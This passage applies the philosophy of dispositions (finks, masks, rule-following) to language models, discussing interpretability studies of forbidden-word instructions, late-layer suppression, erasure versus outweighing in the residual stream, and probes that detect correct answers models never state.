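Handfield and Bird use a nuclear reactor to argue that the obstacle can't be part of the thing that has the disposition. A pile of uranium above critical mass is disposed to melt down. Boron rods hang over it, and if the radiation gets too high, a fail-safe mechanism drops them into the pile and stops the reaction. The uranium alone keeps its disposition when the rods are down, because its atoms are just as fissile, so the rods only mask it. The uranium and the raised rods together are also disposed to melt down, but this disposition is finkish, because the mechanism would remove it by lowering the rods before a meltdown. The uranium, rods and mechanism together are not disposed to melt down at all, assuming the mechanism works.

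The same reasoning applies to a variant of Lewis's sorcerer. Suppose he enchants the glass in advance instead of waiting beside it, giving it an intrinsic property that would make it lose its brittle structure if anyone struck it. Handfield and Bird think this glass is not fragile. Its molecules are arranged as before, but that arrangement no longer makes the glass fragile once it is enchanted.

For masks, Handfield and Bird compare two people who drink milk. Joon is lactose intolerant because his body doesn't produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down. If he mixes lactase into a milky drink, he feels fine, but he is still lactose intolerant and the added lactase is an antidote. Jim's body produces lactase, which breaks down the lactose in his gut. Nobody would say that Jim is also lactose intolerant but has a built-in antidote. The relevant difference seems to be that the enzyme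 is intrinsic to Jim and not to Joon, so Handfield and Bird conclude that a thing with an intrinsic fink or mask for a disposition doesn't have the disposition. The example is good evidence about how people use the phrase "lactose intolerant", but weaker evidence about dispositions that have no everyday name.

### The test of duplicates

Sungho Choi reaches the same conclusion by asking how people decide what dispositions a thing has. He suggests they use two tests. The first is whether the thing would give the response if it received the stimulus. The second is whether some possible duplicate, with the same intrinsic properties and under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. A glass in a box fails the first test but passes the second, since an identical glass on a table is clearly fragile. The enchanted glass fails both tests, and it fails the second because all its duplicates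 are enchanted too.

Handfield's explanation, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, is that calling a glass fragile roughly means that its overall intrinsic state would cause it to break if someone struck it in ideal conditions. An enchantment changes that overall state, so it can't count as interfering with a disposition that rests on it. Shapes are different. Choi imagines a triangular object that would become rectangular as soon as anyone began to count its corners, but is triangular until then. Handfield stresses that this contrast concerns how we apply the word "disposition", not whether shapes physically withstand interference better than dispositions do.

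Lauren Ashwell argues that people who think dispositions are intrinsic should accept intrinsic masks. One of her examples is an acidic fruit that contains miraculin, a real protein that makes acid taste sweet. Choi's view implies that the fruit is not disposed to taste sour. But suppose someone uses a spray that stops miraculin from affecting the tongue. An exact duplicate of the fruit would taste sour to them. If that duplicate is disposed to taste sour, and duplicates have the same dispositions, then the original fruit is also disposed to taste sour, and its miraculin masks the sourness. A defender of Choi could reply that the spray makes a sweet fruit taste sour, much as a grenade makes an iron pot fly apart. That is hard to believe, because the acid would be producing the sour taste the way acid normally does.

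### The berry, the robot and the bird

Ashwell's other example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin, which is harmless if swallowed whole but dangerous if peeled. It seems more natural to say that peeling the berry exposes its poison than that peeling makes it poisonous. Opponents can reply, as with the reactor, that the flesh is poisonous but the whole berry isn't. This reply works less well for the fruit with miraculin. The protein might be everywhere in the fruit, and the fruit might not be sour without it. In that case no separate part has the disposition that the whole is supposed to lack.

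The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ashwell, Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara, Anthony Everett, Simon Kittle, Matthew Tugby and, for a later manuscript, Bird among the critics of the view that dispositions cannot have intrinsic finks. Clarke describes a strong man who acquires a property that would sap his strength whenever he touched something heavy. Clarke also recalls a childhood game of American football in which he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball before reaching it. He says he had the power to score and also a disposition to drop the ball, which masked that power on that occasion.

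Choi objects that such reasoning proves too much. If the strong man is still strong, then aluminium should be disposed to rust and a healthy bird should be disposed to fall. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes metals rust, and it doesn't rust only because it quickly forms a dense layer of oxide. The bird is heavy enough to fall but can fly. Clarke replies that the cases needn't all have the same answer, but Choi wants a principle that separates them.

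Fara's principle is that an intrinsic mask must be temporary. Someone disposed to get a stomach ache from lemons keeps that disposition after drinking milk, which masks it, but would lose it after an operation on the digestive tract. Handfield and Bird are not sure that the milk is intrinsic to the drinker, since being inside something is not enough, just as a person sitting in an office is not an intrinsic feature of the office. Even if Fara is right, they add, a permanent obstacle still removes the disposition. Choi argues against the principle itself, using the example of a brick. One could describe an ordinary brick as a sphere that would roll downhill if its corners didn't get in the way. The corners are permanent, so Fara can deny that the brick is disposed to roll. But a brick that kept changing between a block and a ball would have only temporary corners, and it still wouldn't be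 disposed to roll while it was a block.

Tugby proposes a different principle, using the example of a robot that carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it but contains a device that disconnects the battery at the first touch. If an engineer removes the device and changes nothing else, the robot is plainly disposed to electrocute people, yet it has gained no part or structure that could give it a new disposition. Tugby infers that it had this disposition all along. In general, a thing has an intrinsically finked disposition if it has a part that we would ordinarily take to confer the disposition, and if the obstacle can be removed without adding anything positive. Aluminium fails the second condition, because the only way to stop it forming its protective layer is to turn it into something else, such as an alloy. The brick fails the first, because it has no spherical part in the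 ordinary sense of "part". Tugby accepts that the bird is disposed to fall, because it has to work constantly to stay up.

The argument about the robot assumes that an absence, such as the lack of a safety device, can't help give a thing a disposition. *Finkish Dispositions* offers a reason to doubt this. Lewis points out that everyone agrees absences make some difference to what happens, and he counts that difference as causal. Tugby's conditions are still useful for experiments on models. Deleting layer 20 of the toy model satisfies the second condition, because "Canberra" returns without the experimenter adding anything. If "Canberra" appeared only after further training, the case would be more like the alloy, because the training might have created the disposition it seemed to uncover.

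Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, argues that a stimulus and a response don't fully specify a disposition. A metallurgist in a laboratory at 10 to 20 kelvin might sort metal rods by whether they are disposed to break when dropped. At home she would sort the same rods differently without contradicting herself, because she is ascribing one disposition for extreme cold and another for household temperatures. Similarly, one can sensibly say that a bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres.

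Dispositions also differ in how often they must manifest. If a bird has to fly in 90 per cent of the relevant cases to count as disposed to fly, it can't also be disposed to fall in those circumstances unless falling in 10 per cent of cases is enough. But a footballer might count as disposed to score if he scores in 30 per cent of attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it in 20 per cent of runs. Kittle therefore suggests that two opposed dispositions exclude each other when both require high reliability and their circumstances are the same or one set falls within the other. Choi (2017), in *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, replies that this attempt fails and that no principled distinction is in sight.

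The point about reliability fits models that sample their tokens, whether or not it holds for birds. A model that answers "Sydney" 60 per cent of the time and "Canberra" 30 per cent may well be disposed to give each answer. But the point doesn't help with a model that never says "Canberra", because that model would fall short of any threshold above zero.

### Opposite dispositions

Lewis also thought that a thing could be disposed both to break and not to break when struck. Suppose a glass has a property B that would cause breaking, and a property B* that would make the glass lose B when struck and keep it whole. Then the glass is finkishly disposed to break, because of B, and non-finkishly disposed not to break, because of B*. Lewis calls this result of his reformed analysis surprising but unobjectionable. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, applies a similar idea to people who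 want coffee for the taste but also want to avoid it so they can sleep. She argues that having conflicting desires involves having conflicting dispositions to act.

The toy model doesn't quite fit Lewis's description, because layer 10 stays the same and the model still replies "Sydney". So on Lewis's analysis, a thing can fink its own disposition but not mask it, and masks are the more important case for language models.

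Accounts that count possible cases have the same difficulty. Manley and Wasserman vary the blow, the packing and the sorcerers, but they leave the object unchanged. The berry has its skin in nearly every case in which somebody eats it, so it rarely does any harm. Vetter's account also varies only the surroundings. Asking what would happen in normal conditions doesn't help, because a berry with its skin on is a normal berry. Gebharter and Fischer can count the berry as poisonous by considering a context where the skin is absent, but then they must also count a rubber ball as disposed to break, since it would shatter if cold enough.

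Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum can allow intrinsic masks because they don't define dispositions by conditionals. They treat a disposition as a power that pushes towards an effect with a certain strength, and represent it as a vector. Anything that inhibits the effect is a vector in the opposite direction, and the effect occurs if the total passes a threshold. For example, a vase's fragility pushes towards breaking, while its packing pushes against breaking. An intrinsic mask works the same way, except that the opposing power belongs to the vase itself.

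For a transformer, this is close to a literal description, with the logit of "Sydney" as the threshold that the logit of "Canberra" has to pass. But it makes dispositions very easy to have. If a minor component adds 0.1 to the logit of "Melbourne", the model has a power that pushes towards "Melbourne" too. We can call this disposition very weak, but then the word "disposed" conveys little unless we also give the size of the push. Mumford and Anjum's view also makes powers an irreducible part of the world, which is a large assumption to accept in order to explain the berry example.

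Another account keeps the idea of competing influences but does without irreducible powers. It takes one intrinsic property of the thing and lets everything else vary, including the rest of the thing:

> x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property P such that, in a sufficient proportion of the lawful possibilities where something in x's place has P and undergoes s, that thing gives r.

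For the berry, P might be the chemical composition of its flesh. Suppose there are a hundred equally weighted possibilities in which somebody eats a fruit with such flesh. In sixty, the fruit has no protective skin and harms the eater, while in the other forty it has the skin and is harmless. The flesh alone leads to harm in 60 per cent of cases. If we also require the fruit to have the skin, only the forty harmless cases remain, and the proportion that lead to harm is zero. The flesh has a real influence, which the skin completely undermines. In the same way, someone who rambles when nervous but has firmly resolved to stop can be both disposed to ramble and disposed not to.

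This account therefore bases a disposition on one of a thing's properties, whereas Handfield bases it on all of them together. Much of the dispute comes down to that choice, which one can make explicit. Ashwell calls a disposition superficial if no part of the thing would stop it from showing in ordinary conditions. The berry is poisonous, but not superficially poisonous. Choi objects that a broader notion, which also counts dispositions that aren't superficial, has little practical use. Suppose scientists discovered that every grain of rice contains a lethal compound mixed inseparably with its antidote. Rice would then count as poisonous under the broader notion, although people call things poisonous in order to know what they can safely eat. A defender can answer that someone who calls the rice safe is talking about superficial dispositions.

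For language models, the harder problem is letting everything else vary. If we kept the weights of layer 10 and set all the others at random, almost every resulting model would write gibberish, and "Canberra" would hardly ever appear. Researchers instead remove or change one component and keep the rest of the model. This shows only what the component does in that particular model, and the account requires a broader finding.

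### An adder who makes a mistake

The same dispute arises over what it is to follow a rule. In 1982 Saul Kripke set out a sceptical argument that he found in Wittgenstein but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, didn't endorse. In Handfield and Bird's version, Don means addition by "plus", while Van means a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Neither has ever had to add a number as large as 57, so they have always given the same answers. The obvious explanation of why they nevertheless mean different things is that they have different dispositions. If someone asked for 68 plus 57, Don would answer 125 and Van would answer 5.

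But people make mistakes. Suppose someone adds 189 and 277 and gets 456 instead of 466. The simple conditional analysis implies that this person was disposed to answer 456. If their dispositions fix the rule they follow, then 456 is correct under that rule and they made no mistake. Martin and John Heil reply that the simple analysis is false, and that the person may have been disposed to answer 466, as an adder should be, while something interfered.

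Handfield and Bird accept this reply when a loud noise distracts the person. But people also forget to carry a digit when the room is silent and they have plenty of coffee, pencils and paper, and then the cause lies within them. Some of these causes are permanent. A person with a poor memory can't hold twenty-digit numbers in mind, and nobody can finish a sum that takes two hundred years, because human bodies don't last that long. If a permanent intrinsic obstacle removes a disposition, nobody is disposed to add such numbers correctly, and Kripke's problem returns.

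Lewis's opposite dispositions don't solve it either. If the person who forgot to carry was disposed to answer 466 and also disposed to answer 456, they seem to follow two rules at once. Handfield and Bird call the task of picking out one of these dispositions the privileging problem.

One might try to solve this problem by singling out a part. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can't add longer numbers because its display and memory are limited. Its processor can add any numbers the rest of the machine supplies, so perhaps the rule for addition belongs to the processor, and some part of the brain plays a similar role. Handfield and Bird raise three difficulties. The relevant part of the brain decays like the rest of the body, so it contains its own obstacle. It may also do nothing that looks like adding long numbers, because the basic step adds one pair of digits at a time and the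 whole sum requires memory. Finally, one needs a reason to single out the processor rather than the processor plus the memory. They don't claim that no such reason exists, and they mention biological function as a possible source.

Function is a less reliable guide for a language model than for a calculator. The calculator's designer meant it to add, but the training that produced one component of a model may also have produced the component that opposes it. We would have a better reason to say that a model adds and sometimes slips if we found a component that carries correctly in many other sums and could identify what caused the failure in this one. A correct answer alone doesn't show that the model can add, because it may have memorised the answer. Everett argues that mimics, like masks, can be intrinsic, and a memorised sum inside a model that can't add would be a good candidate for an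 intrinsic mimic.

### Where does the model end?

In an AI system there are at least five candidates for the bearer of a disposition. To compare them, suppose that the developers of the toy model add a hidden instruction, or system prompt, that tells it to answer as an atlas would. With this prompt, layer 20 subtracts only 4 points from "Canberra" instead of 14, so "Canberra" ends at 8, which is 3 points ahead of "Sydney", and has a probability of about 95 per cent. The developers also add an output filter that deletes any reply containing the word "Canberra". If we follow Handfield and Bird and count only the disposition that remains after every obstacle inside the bearer, the verdicts are these:

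| Bearer | Disposed to produce "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia? |
|---|---|
| The activations after layer 10 | Only indirectly: they would make the output step favour the word, and they exist only while the model runs |
| The first ten layers, joined to the output step | Yes, by 12 points to 5 |
| The full weights, without the system prompt | No, by −2 points to 5 |
| The weights plus the system prompt | Yes, by 8 points to 5 |
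| The product, including the prompt and the filter | No, because the filter deletes the word |

Someone who accepts intrinsic masks would change both negative verdicts to "yes, but masked". They would still make the same predictions about what appears on the screen, so the disagreement is about what to call the thing that layer 20 and the filter suppress. This affects how to report an experiment, because the two sides disagree about whether "the model was disposed to say 'Canberra'" is true, though both can accept "the first ten layers favoured 'Canberra' and layer 20 suppressed it".

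Some choices between bearers are only a matter of description. One can say that the weights and the system prompt together are disposed to answer "Canberra" to the question, or that the weights alone are disposed to answer "Canberra" to the prompt followed by the question. One can also call the disposition an extrinsic one that belongs to the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a key that loses its disposition to open a front door when someone changes the lock, although the key itself stays the same. The prompt resembles the milk in Fara's example, because the prompt is inside the system for the length of a conversation, but another copy of the same weights needn't have it.

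Other choices are more constrained, because the bearer must be capable of the response. Handfield and Bird point out that a whole person gives an answer, and that a part of the brain would have a different kind of disposition. Similarly, the first ten layers of a model produce a word only when a researcher connects them to the output step, so decoding "Canberra" at layer 10 doesn't yet show what the whole model is disposed to say.

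The reason for asking also limits the choice of bearer. For someone who uses the product through a website, the relevant bearer is the product with its filter. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the filter and delete layer 20, so they have good reason to ask what the first ten layers would do without layer 20. These two people can give different answers while agreeing on all the facts.

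The choice becomes arbitrary if a researcher may pick any part. A large model has so many components that some subset of them will probably favour "Melbourne", just as a brick contains a spherical region. To avoid this, a researcher can choose the part before looking at the answer and then test it on other questions. If the first ten layers also favour the right capitals for Peru, Kenya and Mongolia, they are a reasonable bearer for a disposition to favour correct capitals, as the uranium is for a disposition to melt down. A set of components that favours the right word only for the question used to select it is more like the sphere in the brick.

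## A word the model is told not to say

Layer 20 of the toy model is hard to classify because it is part of the model it obstructs. An obstacle in the prompt should be easier to classify. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to name the largest planet in the solar system and adds that it must not use the word "Jupiter". If the chatbot then answers "Saturn", the difference comes from the instruction, and the same weights can be run without it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave such requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and traced the forbidden word through its 28 layers.

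### How often the word comes out

Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious single-word answer, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the" (bush) and "The chemical symbol for gold is" (Au). The baseline version asked the model to answer with one word. The other version also told it not to use the obvious word, and named the word. The baseline probability of the word, P0, is a sum over its possible spellings, with or without capitals and a leading space:

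P0 = Σ P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × … × P(the word ends there).

The study calls P0 the word's semantic pressure. P1 is the same sum with the instruction in place. The model then answered each prompt 16 times under the instruction, which gave 40,000 answers.

| P0 | Prompts | Answers that contain the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
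| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

A logistic curve with a slope of 2.76 summarises the trend. With an intercept of about −2.8, which roughly reproduces the rates in the table, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.8 + 2.76 × P0)).

Suppose "Jupiter" has a P0 of 0.9. The sum in the inner bracket is then about −0.32 and p is about 42 per cent, so we would expect the word in roughly 7 of 16 answers. With a P0 of 0.1, p would be about 7 per cent, or about one answer in 16. Single prompts vary widely around the curve, so it predicts the average for many similar prompts better than it predicts the result for "Jupiter".

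Other models obey such instructions more often. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 cards from the Italian edition of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using five related ones. When the prompt listed the forbidden words, 91.2 per cent of descriptions by Gemma-3-4B, an even smaller model, followed the rules. Without the list, 34.0 per cent avoided those words. The larger gpt-oss-20b complied 97.4 per cent of the time when it could reason first and 72.2 per cent when it could not. A description offers more ways to avoid a word than a one-word answer does, so these figures don't contradict Rana's. They show that the failure rate of 44 per cent is specific to one model and task.

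### The last two layers

Rana sorted the prompts by the model's most probable answer under the instruction. In 624 failures that answer was the forbidden word, and the other 1,876 prompts were successes. Across layers 0 to 27, the logit lens shows the word emerging only in the late layers. In successes where the baseline is high, the word's probability climbs until about layer 25 despite the instruction, then falls almost entirely within the last two layers. It ends near 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the instruction.

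Activation patching identifies the same place. Rana ran 250 prompts, half of them failures, with the instruction included, but replaced the residual stream after one layer with the stream from the baseline run. The replacement was limited to the position just before the answer, so later layers could still use the instruction at earlier positions.

In successes, a replacement after any layer up to 25 raised the probability of the word by at most 0.07. A replacement after layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and one after layer 27 by 0.38. The last figure is the full size of the suppression, because only the output step follows layer 27, so replacing that layer's result restores the baseline answer by construction. If the stream entering layer 26 has no trace of the instruction and the word still ends up almost fully suppressed, then layers 26 and 27 can produce most of the suppression by themselves.

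In failures, the replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15 at layer 24. So the stream made the forbidden word more likely with the instruction than without it. However, the sample contains equal numbers of failures from each band of P0, so prompts with a low baseline make up a larger share of it than of failures in general.

Rana also calculated how much each component added to the word's logit. These are the averages for layer 27, under the instruction, for prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8:

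| Outcome | Feed-forward network | Attention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +9.7 | −1.2 | +8.5 |
| Failure | +12.4 | −0.8 | +11.6 |

Without the instruction, the contributions are nearly identical for the two groups of prompts. With it, the contributions differ by about 3.2 logits, which would change the odds of the word by a factor of about 24 if every other logit stayed the same. Most of the difference comes from the feed-forward network.

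Part of this gap follows from how the study defines success. If every prompt had a P0 of 0.9 and the instruction moved P1 to a random value, the prompts that failed would still have a higher P1, and so less suppression, because the forbidden word has to be probable to rank first. Comparing prompts with a similar P0, as Rana does, doesn't remove this problem. The contributions describe what a failure looks like at layer 27 but don't explain why one prompt fails and another succeeds.

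The model usually pays more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not", whether or not it goes on to say the word. The corrected version of the study found this pattern in 89.6 per cent of failures and 92.6 per cent of successes, so it can't be what makes a prompt fail. An earlier version had attributed 87.5 per cent of failures to priming because of this pattern.

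### A mask, or a different question?

When P0 is 0.9, almost any account implies that the model is disposed to answer the question with the obvious word. The instruction makes the word much less likely but doesn't change the weights, and a second copy of the weights without the instruction would still give the word. By the test of duplicates, under which the boxed glass is fragile, the model keeps its disposition and the instruction masks it. The instruction masks it only partly, because P1 is 0.22 and the model still gives the word in about one in five answers.

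Someone may object that adding the instruction makes a different prompt, so the model is disposed to answer "Jupiter" to one prompt and "Saturn" to the other, does both, and nothing is masked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of how to analyse a disposition from the question of what its stimulus is, and the objection is about the stimulus. If the stimulus is the exact text of the prompt, the objection is correct. But the same reasoning would rule out the standard examples of masks, since striking a packed glass also differs from striking a bare one. Choi defends the simple analysis in much this way. *Teleological Dispositions* replies that, if Choi were right, it would be hard to see why so many people have found finks and masks to be counterexamples.

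The experiment gives a better reason to speak of a mask. The forbidden word comes out about eight times as often in the highest band of P0 as in the lowest, so the tendency that the question produces by itself still seems to operate when the instruction is present. If the two prompts triggered unrelated dispositions, the strength of one would not predict the strength of the other. The word also climbs until layer 25 and then falls, as we would expect if a mask interrupts a process that the question has started. If the instruction had turned the question into a different one, we would not expect the word to climb at all.

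This argument has a gap, because the instruction also mentions the word, and the mention could cause some of the climb. The baseline prompts don't mention the word, so they can't rule this out. A third version of each prompt could name the word without forbidding it, for example with the remark that "Jupiter" has seven letters. If the word climbed just as high in the baseline as in that version, the mention would not be responsible.

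The account in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* doesn't require us to choose between the two descriptions. If the stimulus is the question, some cases include the instruction and others don't. People rarely forbid the obvious answer to their own question, so the model would give that answer in a large proportion of cases and counts as disposed to give it. If the stimulus is the question together with the instruction, every case includes the instruction, and the model would give that answer in a much smaller proportion of them.

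Another worry is that the mask is less external than it looks. Packing protects any glass, but an instruction works only on a model that follows instructions, and that tendency is in the weights. But in the reactor that Handfield and Bird class as not disposed to melt down, the overheating itself triggers the fail-safe. With the model, somebody has to add the instruction, because the question about the planet doesn't trigger it. The model is more like a reactor with no automatic fail-safe, which is disposed to melt down even if it always stops when an operator presses a button.

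Candussio and colleagues also tested an obstacle entirely outside the model. Their program set the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before it picked the next token, which raised compliance for Gemma-3-4B to 98.5 per cent. The model computes its logits as usual, and the program then overrides them.

The baseline is essential here, as a similar experiment with a low baseline shows. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe scenes such as an arctic landscape, sometimes with an instruction not to mention a white bear. They kept only the runs in which the model obeyed. Probes still found the forbidden concept easily. At the concept's own tokens in layer 4, the average probe score was 0.883 when the prompt forbade the concept, 0.873 when the prompt asked for it and 0.073 when the prompt left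 it out. Indirect descriptions of the concept also raised the scores in three models.

Without any instruction, the model mentioned the concept in only 10.0 per cent of its descriptions, so it usually had little disposition to mention it that an instruction could mask. The probes show that the model encodes a concept that the prompt has just given it. Ramnauth and Scassellati leave open whether the encoded concept helps the model to obey or is merely present when it obeys.

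### Erased or outweighed?

An instruction can't be a fink if the disposition's causal basis is in the weights, because a fink has to remove that basis and an instruction doesn't change the weights. But the same question applies to the activations. By layer 25, the residual stream contains something that favours "Jupiter" and would produce the word if the output step came next. Layers 26 and 27 might erase it, which would be a fink for the stream's disposition, or leave it there and add something stronger, which would be a mask.

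The probability of the word falls in both cases, so the logit lens can't tell them apart. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, provide a measurement that could. If b is the vector that some component wrote and a is the residual stream at a later point, the projection ratio is

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|².

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, one for "Jupiter" and one for "Saturn", and an early layer writes b = (3, 0). If later layers add (0, 5), the stream becomes (3, 5). "Saturn" has the larger value, but the ratio is 9/9 = 1, so all of what the early layer wrote remains. If they add (−3, 5) instead, the stream becomes (0, 5). "Saturn" still has the larger value, but the ratio is now 0.

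Erasure does happen in real models. In a small four-layer transformer, Janiak and colleagues found that the output of one early attention head had a ratio of about 1 until several later heads wrote against it, which reduced the ratio to 0.12. When they prevented those later heads from reading the early head's output, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the erasure was a response to what the early head had written. It seems to clear space after other components have used the information, and it has nothing to do with forbidden words.

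There is some indirect evidence of outweighing for the forbidden word in Qwen. Even in successes, layer 27 adds about 8.5 to the word's logit, yet the word's probability falls, which could happen if rival words gained even more. The evidence is weak because the logit lens rescales the stream at each layer and the calculation of logit contributions doesn't. Some of the 8.5 may also be an increase that every word receives, which wouldn't change the probabilities.

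Work on negation in other models also suggests that rivals matter. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could answer by making amphibians less likely, or by first building a representation of "not an amphibian" that favours mammals. In Llama-3.1-8B they found signs of the second process in more than 80 per cent of examples and signs of the first in more than 30 per cent. Describing something by what it is not is a different task from avoiding a forbidden word, and attention in the late layers behaves differently too. It pushes against the forbidden word in Rana's experiment, but Zhou and colleagues found that it often promotes the wrong answer. Disabling it raised Llama's accuracy on the negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent.

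Some evidence also supports erasure. A transformer has to stop representing the current word to predict the next, and one view was that later updates bury it rather than remove it. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined neurons that detect particular tokens and found that over 80 per cent of them write in a direction pointing away from the token they detect. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that neurons which suppress tokens are most common in the final layers. Its explanations include that these neurons delete features, which is clearly erasure, and that they lower the probability of unsuitable tokens or adjust the model's confidence, which may not be.

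A similar fall in larger models shows why the choice of measurement matters. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models copied a sentence while instructed to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Most models represented the word more strongly than usual even when told not to think about it. The representation fell back to its usual level by the final layer in Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the Claude 3 models. The paper suggests that a confident prediction of the next token may drown out the unrelated word.

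The experimenters measured the representation by cosine similarity, which divides a · b by the lengths of both vectors. If the stream in the example grew from (3, 0) to (3, 40), the cosine would fall from 1 to about 0.07, although the projection ratio would still be 1. The cosine can therefore make a word look erased when later layers have only added large components in other directions.

The obvious experiment on Qwen would be to take the vectors that raise the forbidden word before layer 26 and calculate their projection ratio after layer 27. If the ratio fell towards zero, one could block layers 26 and 27 from reading those vectors and see whether it recovered. Deleting the vectors would be less informative. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a word only if earlier layers already predict it and it also appears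 earlier in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the head lowers "love", which makes "war" more likely. If one deletes the component that predicted "love", the head stops lowering the word, so the two changes partly cancel out and the deleted component seems less important than it was.

The fall may also have no single source. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined an apparent suppression in layers 28 to 35 of another model. The hypothesis was that the feed-forward networks in those layers caused it, but none had a large enough effect on its own. The experiments also could not rule out that the apparent suppression was partly an artefact of the final normalisation.

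### When the ban produces the word

In 170 of the 624 failures, P1 was higher than P0, so the instruction made the forbidden word more likely. The same happened in about 240 successes (12.8 per cent). So the model failed on about 41 per cent of the prompts where the instruction made the word more likely, and on about 22 per cent of the others. Some of the increases may be noise, because the same prompt can give different probabilities when the computer processes it alongside different prompts. The typical difference was 0.003, but the largest in a check of 250 prompts was 0.18.

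A rise in probability doesn't by itself show that the model said the word because of the instruction. If P0 is 0.80 and P1 is 0.85, the model would probably have said it anyway, but if P0 is 0.1 and P1 is 0.6, the instruction causes most of the word's appearances. Rana finds that when the model fails at low P0, the instruction has typically raised the word's probability.

These cases resemble a reverse fink, like the sorcerer's plastic cup that would turn brittle on impact, because a model with little tendency to say "Jupiter" acquires one when someone tells it not to. Whether the comparison holds depends on whether the disposition belongs to the weights or to the model in the middle of a conversation. The sorcerer is outside the cup, but whatever makes the model answer "Jupiter" when told not to is in the weights, and was there before the instruction. So the weights were already disposed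 to produce the word when someone forbids it, much as some people are disposed to laugh when told to keep a straight face. The model in the middle of a conversation does gain a new disposition from the instruction. But in Rana's prompts the instruction comes before the question, whereas a strict reverse fink would act when the question arrived, so this is more like switching on the dead wire before anyone touches it.

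It is also unclear how common the effect is. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on prompts that named a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word and then continued with filler text. The forbidden word was often most probable soon after the instruction and became less probable as the filler grew longer, especially when the filler was about the topic. But the baseline was the same instruction followed by the longest filler, so the difference may partly reflect how recently the word appeared. A word that has just appeared in a text is often more likely to appear again, even if it wasn't forbidden. The difference was largest in some of the mid-sized models, while GPT-OSS-20B showed almost none and sometimes the reverse.

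## Correct answers that never come out

When a model avoids "Jupiter" because someone has forbidden it, removing the instruction brings the word back. Models also fail to give correct answers that nobody has forbidden. They get many factual questions wrong every time, yet researchers have found signs of the right answer inside some models that never give it.

### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared the factual knowledge stored in three open models with what the models express. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each answered about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. The answers to these questions are hard to guess.

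They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. One takes a set of candidate answers to a question, scores each of them by some method, and calculates

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer).

A model with K = 1 knows the answer perfectly according to that scoring method. Three of the methods use only output probabilities. One uses the probability that the model would write the answer, and another adjusts this probability for length. For the third, called P(True), the experimenters show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct and measure the probability of a "correct" verdict. The internal method applies a linear probe to the model's activations after it has processed the question and the proposed answer together.

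The candidates for each question were the model's most probable answer and 1,000 samples. For 64 per cent of questions, these didn't include the database's answer, so the experimenters added it. The probe gave a higher average K than any output-based method for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the output-based methods, so these models were better at judging answers than at writing them.

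For 56 per cent of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it. Also requiring the calculated probability of the right answer to be below 1 per cent reduced this to 7.2 per cent. When the model never gave a right answer, the probe failed to rank the right answer first about five times out of six.

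### A bus and an engine

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
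| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so K is 3/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" only ties with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

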